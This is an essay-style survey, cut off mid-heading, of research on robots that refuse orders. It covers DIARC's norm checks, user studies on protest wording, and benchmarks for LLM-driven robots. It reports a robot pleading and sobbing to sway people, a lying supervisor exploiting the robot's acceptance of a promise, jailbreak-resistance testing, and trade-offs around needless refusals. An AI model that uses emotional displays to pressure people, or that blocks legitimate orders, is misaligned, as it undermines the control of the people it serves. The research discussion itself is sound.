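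*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes three robots that obey too readily. One follows a stranger down the street. Another leaves the common area of a care home, where it is supposed to be available, because a resident wants help in her room. A third, told by a builder to get one more plank for the floor, rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The care-home case is less clear, because a resident who asks for help may need the robot more than anyone in the common area.

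Briggs and Scheutz concentrate on role and permissibility, which the belief component handles with one central rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot, φ is what the person wants done, and ∧ means "and". The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and has no permission to omit it. In standard deontic logic, these two conditions would be equivalent, but Briggs and Scheutz's program derives obligations and permissions from separate rules, so an explicit permission to omit φ releases the robot from its duty to do it.

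The robot's obligations depend on people's roles. It is obliged to do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is reserved for an administrator, and to pursue those reserved goals when an administrator wants them. A single principle releases it from these obligations by permitting it to omit any action that could harm someone, including itself.

With only these rules, the care-home robot would accept the order to fetch the cup even if nobody had answered the bedroom door, because the assistant is its supervisor and no rule counts entering uninvited as harm. To prevent this, a builder would have to add a rule that releases the robot from orders to enter without permission.

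The safety principle also doesn't account for degrees of danger. Suppose a nurse orders a robot to stop a wheelchair that is rolling towards the stairs, and a rule predicts that the robot might scratch its arm. The robot then has permission to omit the action, so the program can't derive the goal and the wheelchair keeps rolling. A person with the same permission might still choose to help, but the program never chooses an action it has permission to omit.

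Orders from two people can also conflict. If one supervisor wants the cup fetched and another wants it left alone, DIARC adopts both goals under this rule. It attaches priorities to goals, but Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how it would set them here.

### The robot at the edge of a table

Before the robot replies to an order, its dialogue component makes four checks:

1. Does the sentence express a wish for the robot to do something?
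2. Does the Goal Manager know a way to do it? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know how.
3. Do the rules support adopting the goal? If not, the robot looks up the facts that prevented this and mentions them.
4. Has the goal failed since the robot adopted it? If so, the robot gives the recorded reason, or a general apology if there is none.

If the order passes, the robot says "Okay".

Briggs and Scheutz filmed a NAO humanoid robot on a desk. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. When the person then tells it to walk forward, it adopts the goal because nothing in its beliefs suggests danger. The walking script switches on the sonar, which detects no surface in front of the robot. The goal fails at the fourth check, and the robot replies that there is "no support ahead".

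The Goal Manager also stores the missing support as a belief. When the person repeats the order, this belief triggers a safety rule, and the order fails at the third check, before the robot tries to move. The robot now objects that walking is unsafe. The person says "I will catch you", the robot says "Okay", and when the person gives the order again, it walks forward.

The safety rule stays the same. It predicts possible harm if there is no support ahead and no exception applies, and the promise supplies an exception. The program can then no longer conclude that walking is unsafe, so the robot loses its permission to stay where it is, and its existing obligation to obey takes effect. Briggs and Scheutz don't explain why the sonar check that stopped the first attempt didn't stop this one too, even though the edge was still there.

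The conversation is useful because the person can tell the robot something its sonar can't detect. But the robot accepts the promise without checking whether the person is close enough, has free hands, or intends to keep it. Nothing in the published rules would cancel the exception if the person walked away. Anyone with a supervisor's authority could lie to get the robot to walk off the table. A similar exception could lead a care robot to let go of an unsteady resident because somebody across the room had promised to hold her.

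In other films, the robot refuses to walk into an obstacle and rejects an order from someone who lacks the required role. Briggs and Scheutz present all of these demonstrations as proof of concept. They hand-coded the part that matches reasons to explanations, so the robot could work out that an order was unacceptable but could explain why only in cases a programmer had foreseen.

### A mug, a squat, a step back and a knife

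Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, rearranged the questions into four. The robot asks whether the speaker is authorised to give the order, whether it can carry the order out, whether it has the relevant obligation or permission, and whether the action conforms to its other norms. They filmed a dialogue for each, using a NAO and a PR2, a wheeled robot that can grasp objects:

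| Order | Reason the robot gave for refusing | What the reason rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a mug | It belongs to Ravenna, and the robot needs her permission | A fact about who owns the mug, and a rule against using other people's property without permission |
| Do a squat | It doesn't know how; after a lesson, it doesn't know how to crouch | No script for squatting, then no entry for crouching, which is one of the steps |
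| Walk backward | It has no rear sensors | A rule that it needs rear sensors or a belief that the area is safe |
| Release a knife | Releasing it is unsafe | A rule that letting go with raised arms and a person in front could cause harm |

In the third dialogue, the person assures the robot that the area behind it is safe. The robot replies that it can't know this because it doesn't trust the person. When the robot can't check a claim, its program lets it believe the claim only if it trusts the speaker. This rule would have prevented a stranger from persuading the NAO to walk off the table.

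The trust condition applies to any fact that the robot can't check, so the robot would also ignore a stranger's warning that a child was standing behind it. A builder could require trust for reassurances but accept warnings from anyone. Pranksters could then stop the robot, but an unnecessary stop is usually better than hitting someone.

In the most elaborate dialogue, the person teaches the robot that a squat means raising its arms, crouching, standing up and lowering its arms. When the person asks for a squat again, the program checks each step of the new script until it finds one that the robot can't do. This locates the problem well, but the explanation is misleading because the robot has no legs, so no lesson could teach it to crouch. Scheutz and colleagues point out that the robot would have said it *cannot* crouch if its database had contained that fact.

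The rule behind the mug dialogue checks whether the owner has ever permitted the use. As written, permission never expires, so Ravenna's consent last year would still count today. The rule for the knife is too narrow, covering only one arrangement of arms, knife and person. A moment earlier, the robot had raised its arms on request while holding the knife, because no rule connected that movement with harm.

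Scheutz and colleagues describe the current methods as very limited. A robot can't foresee every effect of an action, and people may not wait while it tries. The researchers suggest that a robot could refuse when in doubt, or at least say that it hasn't had time to think the order through. They also see a risk in candid explanations, because a robot that reveals whom it trusts shows an impostor whom to imitate.

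### When "which one?" suggests "yes"

An order reaches these checks only after reference resolution, which comes before the Goal Manager. DIARC used to ask for clarification as soon as it couldn't tell which object or person a speaker meant. Jackson and Williams give the example of an order to punch "the student" when there are two students. The robot asks whether the speaker means Alice or Bob. When the speaker chooses Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden, but it hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

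People normally ask only for information they need. If the robot asks which student to punch, it therefore suggests that it would punch at least one of them, even though under its norms it would never carry out the order.

The doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports two experiments on this effect. In one, 60 people in the United States read about a robot and two important laboratory computers. They rated on a seven-point scale whether it would be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer, and whether the robot would think it permissible. Depending on their group, they then imagined telling the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to destroy it. In both groups the robot asked whether they meant the computer on the left or the one on the right, and the participants then answered the two questions again.

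Compared with the inspection group, the destruction group moved towards thinking that the robot would find the act permissible, and also became more accepting of it themselves. Jackson measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference. The Bayes factor was about 9,400 for what participants thought the robot would find permissible and 107 for their own view, and values above 100 usually count as decisive.

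The other experiment used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, being ordered to inspect or knock over a computer. Among 58 people, the Bayes factors were 331 for the view they attributed to the robot and 310 for their own. Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation.

As Jackson acknowledges, the person's order, rather than the robot's question, might have changed people's minds, because only one group encountered an order to do damage. Viewers might also have assumed that a polite person in a laboratory had a good reason to want a computer knocked over. The experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the change would last or affect what people do.

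### Checking every reading before asking

Jackson and Williams repaired the fault by having DIARC examine each possible meaning of an ambiguous order before it replies. For each one, the program does the following:

1. It makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world.
2. It looks for actions that would achieve the goal in that copy.
3. It checks that neither the actions nor their results are forbidden, and that the conditions for each action hold.
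4. It records the meaning as acceptable, or notes why it isn't.

If several acceptable meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, the robot says that it assumes the person meant that one and starts work. If none remain, it explains what is wrong with each possible meaning.

They demonstrated this with a simulated robot, two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile one. The robot may not destroy anything or fetch the fragile vase. When told to get "the notebook", it asks which one. When told to destroy "the notebook", it now refuses to destroy either one instead of asking which is meant. When told to get "the vase", it announces that it will fetch the plastic one and explains that getting the fragile one would require a forbidden state.

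The last reply saves time but can go wrong. Suppose a care home has two residents called Mary, and one is in quarantine in a room the robot isn't allowed to enter. A nurse gives the robot a box of tablets meant for her and tells it to take them to Mary. The robot would take them to the other Mary, and it would break no rule unless a norm also covered whose tablets they were. Jackson and Williams accept that asking for confirmation may be better when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

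The method also works poorly for very vague orders. "Take the thing to the place" might have hundreds of meanings, too many to simulate or list aloud. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, so it can miss harm from dropping something.

To test the repair, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man alone in an office asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". In the old version, Pepper asks whether he means the green one or the red one. In the new version, Pepper says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. The results favoured the new version on every measure:

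| What people judged | Result with the new version | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot would think stealing permissible | Less permissible | 12,924 |
| Whether the robot's reply was appropriate | More appropriate | 7,691 |
| How intelligent the robot seemed | More intelligent | 798 |
| Whether it would be permissible for the robot to steal | Less permissible | 19 |

The man's request was the same in both videos, so it can't explain the differences. This answers the main doubt about Jackson's earlier experiments. However, nobody rated the theft before watching, so the differences may have arisen because the refusal strengthened people's norms, not because the question weakened them. The video of the old version also ended before Pepper could refuse, which it would have done once the man had chosen a box. Jackson and Williams expect that showing this later refusal would reduce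 the difference but not remove it, but they haven't tested this.

### When a robot protests

*When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, used towers of drink cans to test whether people take a robot's refusal seriously. A volunteer watched a NAO put the last can on a red tower and express pride in its work. The volunteer then had to tell the robot to knock down at least one of three towers, and preferably more. An experimenter controlled the robot remotely, so the study tested people's reactions, not DIARC's reasoning.

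When a volunteer first ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built the tower. It pleaded at the second order, knelt and sobbed at the third, and gave in at the fourth. In an earlier experiment with this set-up, about half the volunteers left the red tower standing when the robot protested, while everyone had it knocked down when the robot didn't.

The later study compared a robot that spoke with one whose words appeared on a laptop screen. Of 21 students in each group, 8 spared the tower when the robot spoke and 11 when it used the screen, a difference that was not statistically significant. Briggs and colleagues still conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, which is odd because fewer students spared the tower when the robot spoke. It is safer to conclude that a robot can influence some people without a voice.

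The robot's appearance doesn't seem to matter much either. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference between how people responded to a small humanoid robot's protest and how they responded to a non-humanoid robot's.

It is harder to tell whether people responded to the robot's reasons or to its apparent distress. In the spoken group, four of the six people who explained why they had spared the tower mentioned the emotional display. In the written group, ten of eleven mentioned the robot's reluctance. But the robot in the written group also knelt with its head in its hands, and a crying face appeared on the screen, so neither group saw a protest without an emotional display.

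Emotional displays by a robot can affect people. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in which people had to shake a robot violently. They were more likely to feel guilty if it cried or its eyes grew larger to suggest sadness. A designer could use such displays to support a good refusal, but they would work equally well for a bad one, whereas a person can at least check a stated reason.

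Volunteers in the tower studies also lost little by listening to the robot. They could complete the task without touching the red tower, and leaving it standing harmed nobody. A nurse in a hurry might be much less patient with a robot that argued.

### How politely to refuse

The wording of a refusal affects what people think of the robot. Briggs and Williams' team describe an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two people a board game. When one player leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper either asks a question, such as whether the player is sure about the request, or rebukes the player by saying the request is wrong.

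| Request | Answer with a question | Answer with a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| Look in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

There was stronger evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint than that the question was too mild for the wallet. Only the rebuke for the hint clearly made people like Pepper less. Briggs and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should prefer the gentler wording when it is unsure how serious a request is. This seems right for politeness, but a care robot that is unsure whether an order is dangerous should still make its refusal clear.

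Unlike the question about cash boxes, Pepper's polite question didn't seem to make the request more acceptable, probably because it challenged whether the person should be making the request at all. A question can therefore be a safe way to refuse if it challenges the order instead of asking for details.

A follow-up study with 118 people varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person making the request. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. A designer who only maximised approval could end up making female-presenting robots more deferential. That deference would give people a poor reason to ignore a valid objection.

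### Refusal and obedience

Refusals based on norms are more controversial than refusals because the robot can't do the job. Briggs and colleagues defend them with the example of a robot ordered to drive off a cliff. Objecting alerts the person if the order is a mistake, and refusing protects the robot's owner and the rest of the team if it is malicious. Scheutz makes a similar case in the Robohub article *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), with examples such as a car told to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it. The driver presumably doesn't want to hit the dog, so a car that refuses does what the driver would want.

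That argument works only when the robot knows something the person has missed, and often the person knows more. The area behind the robot with no rear sensors may have been safe. A nurse may have a good reason to enter a bedroom but no time to explain it, and a robot that asks for the reason could delay urgent help. Obedience also keeps responsibility with a person who can answer for the decision. Scheutz concedes that his group's programs are a long way from handling even his everyday examples, which is a reason to limit what they can block by refusing.

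The type of order also matters, because a robot that wrongly refuses to stop continues doing harm, while one that wrongly refuses to start a task usually leaves things as they were, and somebody else can do the job. Builders could therefore let a robot decline to start a task but require it to stop on command, with narrow exceptions for tasks such as supporting someone's weight on the stairs.

The conversation at the table edge is a sensible model for most other orders, if the robot verifies what people tell it. The robot objects, gives its reason, and obeys if an authorised person supplies a fact that removes the danger. It shouldn't obey just because the person repeats the order. In the tower study, 13 of the 21 people who heard the spoken protest insisted until the robot gave in, and the only loss was a stack of cans. If an order could seriously injure someone, the robot has to keep refusing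 however often the person repeats it.

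## Checking plans against the norms of a place in DIARC

A robot that accepts an order still has to choose the steps, and one of them may be forbidden even if the goal is harmless. Whether a step is forbidden can depend on the room, as with taking photographs. In DIARC, the Goal Manager checks for forbidden steps. It originally compared each action with a fixed list, but in 2021 a team at the Colorado School of Mines connected it to a planner that takes the robot's location into account.

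### A list that applies everywhere

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) describe DIARC's early check in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*. The Goal Manager had a list of forbidden actions and states, and it never took an action that was on the list or was known to lead directly to a listed state. The list was the same in every context, so a builder who wanted to stop a robot from photographing people in a washroom had to ban photographs in the whole building.

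DIARC stores tasks as action scripts, which are sequences of steps that may themselves be scripts. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, explain what happens when the robot reaches a step:

1. The program checks that the step isn't forbidden and wouldn't bring about a forbidden state.
2. It checks the step's preconditions, using the sensors if possible and stored knowledge if not.
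3. While the step runs, it monitors any conditions that have to stay true, and cancels the step if one fails.
4. It checks that the step had the intended result.

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dance. The robot must start with its arms down and its head straight, make seven movements, and stay standing throughout. If it falls over, the monitoring stops the dance.

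The program checks each step only when the robot reaches it, so the robot can be well into a task before it finds that a later step is forbidden. For example, it might wake a resident to collect a cup, then find that it isn't allowed to touch the cup.

### Looking for another way

In 2014, Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, described what DIARC should do when a script contains a forbidden action. They were modifying the Action Manager, the component that ran scripts at the time:

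1. It looks for a permitted alternative, and may ask a planner for a completely new plan.
2. If there is none, it consults a moral reasoner, provided the robot has one, about whether leaving the action out would be worse than doing it.
3. If the reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.
4. It records every step, including where it found alternatives and where the reasoner proposed overrides.

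An action stays on the forbidden list after an override, so one exception doesn't turn into a standing permission.

*Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presented a first attempt at such a system. The system detects some norm violations and consults an ethical reasoner when every available action would break a norm. It also records what the robot did and any resulting states that might have violated norms, so the robot can justify itself if people blame it.

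Scheutz and Malle's main example shows what the reasoner would have to settle. A robot called Rob looks after a largely immobile person at home. One morning she is in severe pain and asks for medication. Rob must keep her pain as low as possible, but it must also get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medicine, and the wireless connection is down. Rob knows that the medicine would be harmless. Two rules now conflict:

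- If there is no permission, Rob must not give the medicine.
- If she is in pain, Rob must give the medicine.

Scheutz and Malle suggest that Rob could resolve the conflict by applying the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Since Rob can't reach the supervisor, its duty to obtain permission lapses. They argue that Rob can then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission.

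The last step doesn't follow. Obtaining permission is impossible, but withholding the medicine is possible, so the principle leaves the ban in place. If a failed connection cancelled the ban, it would also cancel it for medicines that could do harm. There may be a good case for relieving the person's pain, but it depends on the low risk of this medicine, not on the failed connection.

The Action Manager would look for alternatives before raising the conflict. It might help the person into a more comfortable position, as Rob offers to do in the example. If that failed, the outcome would depend on the moral reasoner, and Scheutz and Malle don't specify how it would weigh her pain against the rule. The trace is easier to defend, because a supervisor could see from it that Rob had tried to call, found no alternative and acted on an override.

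Scheutz and Malle let designers forbid states as well as actions. It is simpler to forbid letting a patient become dehydrated than to list everything that could lead to it. However, the program then has to work out whether each planned state implies a forbidden one. If it doesn't, the reasoning might never finish, and Scheutz and Malle had no settled way to decide when to stop it.

By 2020, the Goal Manager kept its record in what Frasca and colleagues call an Action Execution Tree. Each entry holds an action, its status and the reason it succeeded or failed. The tree includes the checks as well as the movements and remains available after the task ends. Frasca and colleagues showed a Nao robot answering questions about its performance before, during and after a task.

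The robot can also estimate its chance of success. For a script it has never tried, it multiplies the success rates of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic action it has never performed. This estimate doesn't include the chance that the robot will break a norm along the way. A robot with a 90% chance of delivering hot tea may spill it the other 10% of the time, so the check for forbidden states would need to cover spills too.

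### Comparing the situation with known ones

A list of forbidden actions works badly when the same action is fine or alarming depending on how the robot does it. For their kitchen helper, Sarathy and colleagues proposed comparing each situation with ones that the robot already knows. Someone asks the robot for something to cut a tomato, and it picks up a knife. Before it carries the knife over, the program scores how closely the situation resembles three others:

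| Known situation | Acceptable? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | No | 0.4465 |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | Yes | 0.4285 |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | Yes | 0.2910 |

The closest match is the attack, so the program repairs the plan instead of vetoing it. It changes the script to alert the person before the robot approaches. The saucepan then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

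The program uses only the closest match, so if the flowers had scored just 0.02 higher, it would have approved walking up with a knife and no warning. The scores measure how similar the situations are in structure, not how dangerous they are. The robot would be safer if it had to consider every close match and base its decision on the most dangerous one. Sarathy and colleagues worked through only this example and reported no trials.

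### A planner that uses the robot's location

Jackson and colleagues wanted the robot to find forbidden steps before it started, and to apply different norms in different places. Their version of DIARC works like this:

1. A laser scanner measures distances all around the robot and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. A program divides the cloud into small cubes, extracts features from them and outputs a label for the place, such as "corridor". It has learned which cubes and features distinguish places best.
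2. Each DIARC component reports the actions it can perform, with their preconditions and effects. The Goal Manager passes these to the planner and updates them whenever a component starts or stops.
3. When the robot gets a new goal, the Goal Manager sends it to the planner with the known objects and the current place label.
4. The planner converts the actions, the goal and the norms into a logical formula, and a solver looks for a sequence of actions that makes the formula true.
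5. If there is a solution, the Goal Manager receives a plan that follows the norms at every step. If not, it receives an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of requirements that can't all be met together. The set is minimal, so removing any one of them would end that conflict.

The team chose a laser scanner because it works in poor light and covers all directions, whereas people can easily block a camera's view. Human operators write the norms and the list of places in advance, but other components can add norms through the planner's interface.

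A norm has a context C and an action or state x. The planner turns it into a constraint on every step k of the plan:

- x is forbidden in C: at no step k are C and x both true
- x is obligatory in C: at no step k is C true and x false

The constraint for prohibitions is straightforward. The constraint for obligations works for conditions that must stay true, such as low volume in a bedroom corridor, but works badly for errands because it leaves no time to do them. If tablets are due when planning starts, "when tablets are due, they must have been delivered" is already false at the first step, so no plan can satisfy it. A builder would need to make delivery a goal or add a deadline.

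Jackson and colleagues give no constraint for permissions, so a permission that lifts a ban has to go into the ban's context. For the care-home bedroom, the context would be "in the bedroom without permission".

### Asking for a report in the washroom

The team tested the planner with a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot with no arms. A person ordered it to "report occupants" in a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. In each place, it had to make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, and then report. The only norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom.

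In the corridor, the laboratory and the study room, the planner returned the same plan of a noise, a picture and a report. In the washroom, it returned an unsatisfiable core stating that taking a picture is incompatible with being there. With only these three actions available, the conflict comes from four requirements:

- The robot must report the occupants.
- Reporting requires a picture.
- The robot is in the washroom.
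- It must not take a picture in the washroom.

If any one of these were removed, the planner could succeed. The rule that a picture requires a noise isn't part of the conflict, because the picture would still be forbidden without it. The core is useful for explanation because it leaves out everything that made no difference.

Even with a ban that applied only in washrooms, the old Goal Manager would have done worse than the planner, which rejects the task at the start. Making a noise is allowed, so the robot would have startled everyone in the washroom before it reached the forbidden step.

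The demonstration covered much less than a working robot would need. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the team replayed laser scans recorded earlier. The planner produced plans, but the robot didn't carry them out because the software to turn them into DIARC's action scripts didn't exist yet. The robot also didn't put its refusal into words. The test used only one norm, so it couldn't show how the planner handles conflicting norms. The paper gives no figures for how often the program recognised the place correctly.

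The norm itself would need more work. Its logical form prohibits "a picture has been taken" and "the robot is in the washroom" from being true at the same time. In the planning language the team used, a fact normally stays true until another action makes it false. A plan to photograph the study room and then cross the washroom would therefore break the norm, even though it wouldn't invade anyone's privacy in the washroom.

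There are loopholes in the other direction too. If another component offered an action called "record video", the planner could use it in the washroom, because the norm mentions only pictures. The order also doesn't name a room, so a planner that could move the robot might have it go into the corridor, take a picture there and report that. A solver is good at finding such gaps because it searches for any sequence that satisfies the formula. Forbidding the state "an image of someone in the washroom exists" would close the first gap, and naming the room in the goal would close the second.

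### When the label is wrong or out of date

The planner treats the place label as a fact. If the program mislabeled the washroom as the study room, the planner would let the robot take the picture. The opposite mistake would only make the robot refuse a harmless order. The ban should therefore apply whenever the robot can't rule out that it is in a washroom, like the ban for the car that can't rule out a cyclist. For this, the program would have to output a confidence level with each label.

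A new place causes a similar problem. The system can label only the places on its list, so a changing room would have no label of its own. Even if it had one, the washroom norm wouldn't cover it. Correct labels may not be enough either. A robot in the corridor could photograph the washroom through an open door without breaking the norm, because the norm depends on where the robot is, not where its camera points. Jackson and colleagues note that more sensors could supply other kinds of context.

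The label can also go out of date, because the Goal Manager sends it to the planner only once for each plan. Suppose the robot is following a nurse along the corridor when she asks it to report the occupants. The planner approves a plan to make a noise, take a picture and then report. After the robot makes the noise, the nurse walks into the washroom and the robot follows. Nothing in the plan forbids taking the picture there, because the planner assumed that the robot would still be in the corridor.

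DIARC already has a mechanism that could prevent this. A builder could make "not in the washroom" one of the conditions that the Goal Manager monitors while the robot takes a picture, so that a change of label would cancel the step. The Goal Manager could also recheck the norms before every step, which takes far less work than making a new plan, and request a new plan only if a check failed. Both methods would depend on the label changing as soon as the robot went through the door.

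A robot can stop halfway through taking a photograph with little consequence, but a robot helping someone out of a chair would need a safe fallback, as it would with a veto.

### Work since 2021

Members of the groups behind DIARC have since worked on explaining refusals and predicting violations. In their article on the mug and the knife, Scheutz and colleagues point out that a robot may discover a violation only while carrying out a task. They suggest that it simulate the task first, then tell the person which failures are likely and which assumptions it has made. For the nurse in the corridor, one of those assumptions would be that nobody goes into the washroom.

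Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) describes a patent that Scheutz received for a more general test. The system copies the robot's operating software and runs the copy in simulated situations. If the copy meets the standards for following norms, the real robot can continue; otherwise, the system can override the robot's actions or shut it down.

Testing in simulation would check what the whole program does, including any learned parts that a planner can't inspect. But it can only reveal faults that come up in the simulated situations. For example, a robot that takes pictures everywhere, even in washrooms, could pass if the simulation had no washroom.

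An unsatisfiable core may include only one of several reasons for a refusal. Suppose the robot is in the washroom and its camera is broken. Either fact alone rules out the report, so the solver could return a core that includes only the broken camera. The person might then repair the camera and give the order again. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied orders that a robot is both unable and not allowed to carry out. They varied how serious each problem was and asked people which reply they preferred. The results suggest that a robot should consistently mention the norm, and should add its inability only in some contexts. A planner that explains refusals should therefore check for a conflict with a norm even after it has found another reason to refuse.

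DIARC robots can also learn new tasks from conversation, so the norms have to cover those tasks too. *Sous Chef?* (Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson, 2025) gives an overview of the latest version of DIARC and describes how people can teach a team of robots to assemble food as in a fast-food restaurant. A norm about a named action covers a newly taught task only if the program checks the task's individual steps. The Goal Manager checks them when it runs a script, so a ban on taking pictures would still apply to a new task called "check the room" that included taking one.

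Norms can also help a robot understand what an order means. If someone in a care home asks for "the cup" and there is a clean one and a dirty one, the norm against serving drinks in dirty cups suggests which one to bring. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of human-checked test cases for whether language models can use norms in this way. The tests found a weakness in leading models. A robot that relied on such a model to interpret the order could pass the wrong cup to the planner, and a norm about rooms wouldn't catch the mistake.

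## Robots that plan with language models

If a language model tells a planner to fetch the wrong cup, the planner can still check the steps for fetching it. In many newer robots, the language model chooses the steps itself, without a separate planner. Language models do less in Principles2Plan, where one drafts rules for a conventional planner, and in SONAR, where one mostly words the robot's replies. A model that chooses the steps has learned a huge number of norms from its training text, but it doesn't store them as rules that an engineer could look up, edit or switch off.

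### From an instruction to a movement

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model takes the instruction and camera images, works out the steps, tracks progress and retries failed steps. To carry out each step, it calls a vision-language-action model, which converts images and words into motor commands. Using this system, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can into a green bin on a low shelf. Longer tasks can involve hundreds of decisions. In November, Parada (2026) announced a more capable action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

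The steps are in words, so a builder could check them against norms, as with HomeBody's named skills. But a check on the words would miss the problem if a robot told to "pick up the cup" reached across a sleeping resident's face. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind uses several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before the robot acts to low-level systems that avoid collisions.

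### Norms in the training and the prompt

Builders can train the model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave its first reasoning models for robots extra training on safety questions and answers. Training can cover situations that nobody would think to write a rule for. But if a care home changes its visiting hours, nobody can find the old hours in the network and correct them.

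The prompt, the text the model receives with each task, is much easier to change. A manager could give the robot a norm immediately by adding "do not enter a bedroom without permission". The model still has to work out when the norm applies and what it requires, and nothing prevents it from planning a step that breaks the norm.

In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning about safety constraints. This helps people find mistakes, but the written reasoning is weak evidence that a model will follow the constraints, since a model can describe a norm correctly and then choose an action that violates it.

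### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that guides the model when it chooses or judges an action. Google DeepMind wrote one for AutoRT, a system that gathers training data by having language models pick tasks for robots. OODA Loop describes this constitution as a set of safety prompts, inspired by Asimov's three laws, with instructions to avoid tasks involving humans or animals. This restriction suits data collection, but it would rule out almost all of a care robot's work.

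*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to generate constitutions automatically from real-world data. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on hospital injury reports and photographs of real scenes. The benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Its main measure is the alignment rate, the share of a model's verdicts that match human judgements of what is safe.

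With one generated constitution, the alignment rate, or share of verdicts that matched people's, was 68.7%. It rose to 80.6% after a program amended the rules. The best rate with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none. People can read and edit these rules, unlike norms learned in training. However, the best constitution still led to disagreement with people on nearly one verdict in six, and the alignment rate counts needless refusals and missed dangers together.

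Newer versions of the benchmark are closer to what a robot does. ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and questions about physical constraints. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November and measures resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass a robot's safeguards. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That figure matters for security, but it doesn't measure whether a care home robot will follow norms such as knocking when nobody is trying to trick it.

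These tests mainly concern physical safety, where the newer models have improved. In the model card for its July reasoning model, Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. The robots should stop when someone comes too close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

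### GRACE: a symbolic check around the model

A constitution leaves the interpretation of the rules to the same neural network that plans the task. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that nobody can then see why the network reached its verdict. Their architecture, GRACE, gives that job to explicit logic, unlike the neuro-symbolic governor for a robot arm, in which a small language model judged the risk. GRACE works in three stages:

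1. The Moral Module turns observations into facts, applies a stored set of reasons to them, and lists the types of action that are permitted.
2. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the language model, picks a specific action that serves its goal and fits one of those types.
3. The Guard checks the action against the list. If it doesn't fit, the Guard blocks it and may ask for another.

A person or committee, called the Moral Advisor, can correct the system afterwards by stating what it should have done and why. The Moral Module then adds that reason to its set.

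Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant. It has a reason to protect private information and a stronger reason to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy reason applies because the message reveals the patient's location. The assistant therefore protects the information and does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy.

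If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the reason to report the risk conflicts with the reason to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The Moral Module lists both actions as permitted and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. If that module chooses to report the risk, the Guard can still reject the call if the number isn't an emergency number.

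This is a serious weakness, because the hardest moral choice is left to the part of the system that pursues goals, and that part's reasoning is the hardest to inspect. A care-home robot would be safer if it called a member of staff whenever two unranked reasons conflicted. Corrections also come only after a mistake, so they can't protect the first patient it harms.

GRACE narrows the options before the model chooses, like the Pac-Man supervisor and unlike Arkin's governor. Small prototypes have applied the approach to reinforcement learning and to language models. Jahn and colleagues are building a full version and plan to measure its reliability and how much it reduces performance. On a robot, GRACE would also depend on perception, as the other rule-based checks do.

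### NormAct: noticing a norm and following it

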